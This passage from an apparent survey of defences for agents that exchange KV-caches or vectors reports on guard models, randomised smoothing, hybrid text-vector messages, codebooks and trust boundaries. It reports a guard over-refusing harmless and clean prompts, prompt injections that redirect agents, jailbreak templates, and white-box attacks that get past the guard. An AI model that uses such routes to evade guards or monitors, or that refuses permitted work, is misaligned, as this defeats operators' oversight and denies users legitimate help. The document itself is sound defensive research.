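| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 14.0% |

With p1, the target was about as safe as when it read the requests itself. Compared with an unguarded handoff, it lost at most 1.8 points on MMLU and gained up to 10 on GSM8K, presumably because the correction also repairs some of the mapper's errors. With p2, the target gave fewer harmful answers than it did on its own, but partly because it also refused too many harmless requests, including 87.4% of those written as role-play on Llama. Baser and colleagues therefore recommend p1 by default.

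On long prompts, the guard adds between 3.6% and 8.2% of the time the target would need to read the text, so most of the saving from the handoff remains.

It is less certain how well the guard works in new conditions. With CacheBridge on Qwen, p2 lowered the rate of harmful answers from 55.0% to only 33.8%. After Baser and colleagues retrained it for that mapper, the rate fell to 19.6%. On Llama, both variants made one family of jailbreak templates more effective. These templates succeeded 45% to 62% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the target alone. The tests used the same de-aligned copies as the training, so they don't show how the guard handles an unfamiliar copy.

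Against prompt injection, the guard makes the target refuse. In the test with Meta-SecAlign-8B, p1 lowered the share of injections followed from 29.6% to 10.0%, and p2 lowered it to zero. The target refused 24.2% of the prompts that contained an injection with p1 and 94% with p2, rather than ignoring the planted instruction and completing the user's task. It also refused 18% of the clean prompts with p2 and none with p1. Refusing is safer than obeying, but a stranger could stop an agent's work by planting an instruction in a page the agent has to read. A guard trained on injections might do better, since this one's training data contained harmful requests and no injections.

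An attacker who knows the guard's weights can still get past it. Baser and colleagues defeated the guard's correction in the probe experiment described earlier, getting harmful answers to 73.3% to 87.5% of requests. A source adapted without access to the guard got harmful answers to only 12.1% of requests on Qwen and 9.2% on Llama, so an operator has to keep the weights secret. The published tests don't show whether an attacker could train a substitute guard from the same recipe and adapt the source to that.

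### Certified bounds

A defence that works against known attacks may fail against the next one, so researchers also look for guarantees. The most scalable method is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common result. If that result has probability *p*, no change to the input smaller than

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here σ is the size of the noise on each number, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Informally, a small shift of the input barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it.

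Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, apply randomized smoothing to models that write text. A second model sorts each answer into harmful or harmless, so each open-ended answer becomes a vote for one of two options. The guarantee covers only changes to the picture, and it holds as long as the second model is right more than half the time. Earlier work needed 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each input, and their analysis cuts that number by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little loss.

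Other bounds also do not cover vector messages. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends the approach to the internal vectors that a model computes from an altered input, but an attacker who writes to a cache can change those vectors directly. *CluCERT* (2025) covers text and keeps only the random changes that preserve meaning, because most tend to destroy grammar and meaning. Noise is easier to add to a vector than to a sentence, and Seferis and colleagues note that the method could in principle work on embeddings.

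The obstacle for caches is their size. If the target gives a harmless answer to all of 100 noisy copies, then at 99.9% confidence *p* is at least 93.3%, and *R* is about 1.5σ. One position in Qwen3-4B's cache has 73,728 numbers, so noise of size σ on each of them has a typical total length of σ√73,728, or about 272σ. The model would have to keep working under that much noise, but the guarantee would cover only tampering less than 1% as large. For a cache of 1,000 positions, it would cover only tampering up to about 0.02% as large as the noise. The receiver would also have to generate 100 answers to check one message.

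Even a much larger radius would guarantee only that the verdict is stable. It wouldn't help against a sender that correctly computed a cache from a malicious page, because nobody altered that cache. So none of these bounds is currently practical for a handoff between language models.

### Rereading the untrusted text

The most direct remedy for a weakened target is to let it read the untrusted text itself. This restores only the defences the target already has, such as Meta-SecAlign-8B's resistance to injections. In Baser and colleagues' tests, the targets still answered some plain harmful requests on their own.

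If the target rereads everything, the handoff saves no prefill. The operator then gives up the speedup from the mapper by Heo and colleagues, which makes prefill 2.7 to 25 times as fast, according to Baser and colleagues. The source might still help choose what the target reads. For example, a subagent could go through 40,000 tokens and forward the few relevant passages as text.

The target could also reread only part of the context. *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (2026) suggests how much this would slow the system, though it measured accuracy and not safety. Reusing caches in a new context lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 13.7 points. Recomputing a limited part of the cache restored the accuracy, but reduced the speedup over a system without reuse from 7.63 times to 2.85 times.

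For security, the operator would have to choose what to recompute based on where it came from. Every position after a malicious page may have attended to it, so the target has to recompute the page and everything that follows. Recomputing scattered entries isn't enough, since it usually failed to stop the HijackKV attack on shared caches.

It would therefore help to put untrusted text last. The target could take the trusted instructions and files as a mapped cache, then read the page itself. Existing mappers should allow this, since the target can already add its own entries to a mapped cache. But the subagent always read the page in Baser and colleagues' injection tests, so those tests don't show whether a hardened model would resist injected instructions when its trusted instructions come from a mapper. The researchers expect the defence to fail in the reverse order, when the target reads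 its instructions and receives the page as a cache.

### Combining text and vectors

*HyLaT* splits each message into six vectors for the explanation and a short text for the conclusion. A single model first learns to produce both parts, then agents practise on each other's messages. The table compares *HyLaT* with two systems trained on the same data. Three agents, all running the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, discussed each question for two rounds. Accuracy is the average over eight question sets.

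| Messages between agents | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.47 s |
| Vectors and text | 57.8% | 72 | 1.47 s |
| Vectors only, text in the last round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.70 s |

Adding the short text doubled the time compared with vectors alone, but the mixed system was still 3.7 times as fast as text alone and almost as accurate. The experiments only covered models up to 3 billion parameters, and the method doesn't yet run on standard serving software such as vLLM.

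The safety gain is modest because an auditor can read every conclusion and notice when an agent changes its answer, but can't read the reasons or check that the vectors agree with the text. In Brito and Baquero's system, the readable statements showed no sign of tampering. *HyLaT* stayed accurate with moderate random noise in its vectors, which its developers credit to the text part. This is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker, however, because the damaging changes in other experiments were carefully chosen.

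Another advantage of the mixed format, and a more important one for security, is that *HyLaT* agents can work in a group with agents that use ordinary text. An operator could therefore pass on only the text part of messages from untrusted senders, and reserve vectors for messages between its own agents.

### Restricting messages to a finite code

A receiver could also accept only vectors from a fixed list, called a codebook. The sender finds the entry nearest to each vector and sends that entry's number, which takes 16 bits if the codebook has 65,536 entries. The receiver looks up the number in its own copy of the codebook. Engineers call this vector quantisation and have long used it to compress sound and images.

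This would restore a finite vocabulary, one of the conditions that make text testable. An attacker could no longer send a vector tuned by gradients and would have to search through combinations of entries, as GCG does with tokens. If the entries go in at the target model's input, the target also computes its own keys and values for them instead of receiving ones computed by another model.

The code has to be small as well as finite. Rounding every number in a cache to 4 bits also gives a finite set, but a single position in Qwen3-4B would still have 2²⁹⁴⁹¹² possible values. A message of six codebook entries has 2⁹⁶ possible values, which is too many to test one by one but few enough to sample systematically. A person still couldn't read these messages, and safety training on text might not cover them, much as it can fail to cover a rare language. Developers would therefore have to train the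 target to refuse harmful requests in the code.

The main drawback is probably that a message carries less information. A message of six entries takes about as many steps to produce as six free vectors, so it should be nearly as fast, but it holds only 96 bits, less than six ordinary tokens can hold. *HyLaT* and the cache mappers send unrestricted numbers, so their results don't show how much accuracy would be lost with a code this small.

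### Keeping vectors inside a trust boundary

The strictest option is to ban vector messages between parties that don't trust each other. Agents could still exchange caches within one operator's system, but anything crossing its boundary would be text. This prevents outside senders from submitting a cache filled with arbitrary numbers or produced by a de-aligned model. Filters and the target's own training then work as their developers intended.

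Messages that cross the boundary lose the whole speed advantage, which was about fourfold for LatentMAS and SwaT. Few operators would be affected today, because such exchanges are still rare. Operators could still reuse a model's own cache on its own servers.

A boundary around an organisation isn't enough, though. A subagent run by the same operator as the main agent may have just read a stranger's web page, and its cache is then as risky as the page. The ban would have to keep any cache computed from untrusted text with the agent that read it. The operator's software would need to record which caches depend on which sources, and signed manifests could carry that record.

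Text from the subagent can be harmful too. In Baser and colleagues' tests, the subagent often followed injections when it answered by itself, so an attacker might well influence the summary it writes. But the main agent would read that summary with its own defences in place, and an operator investigating an incident could also read it.
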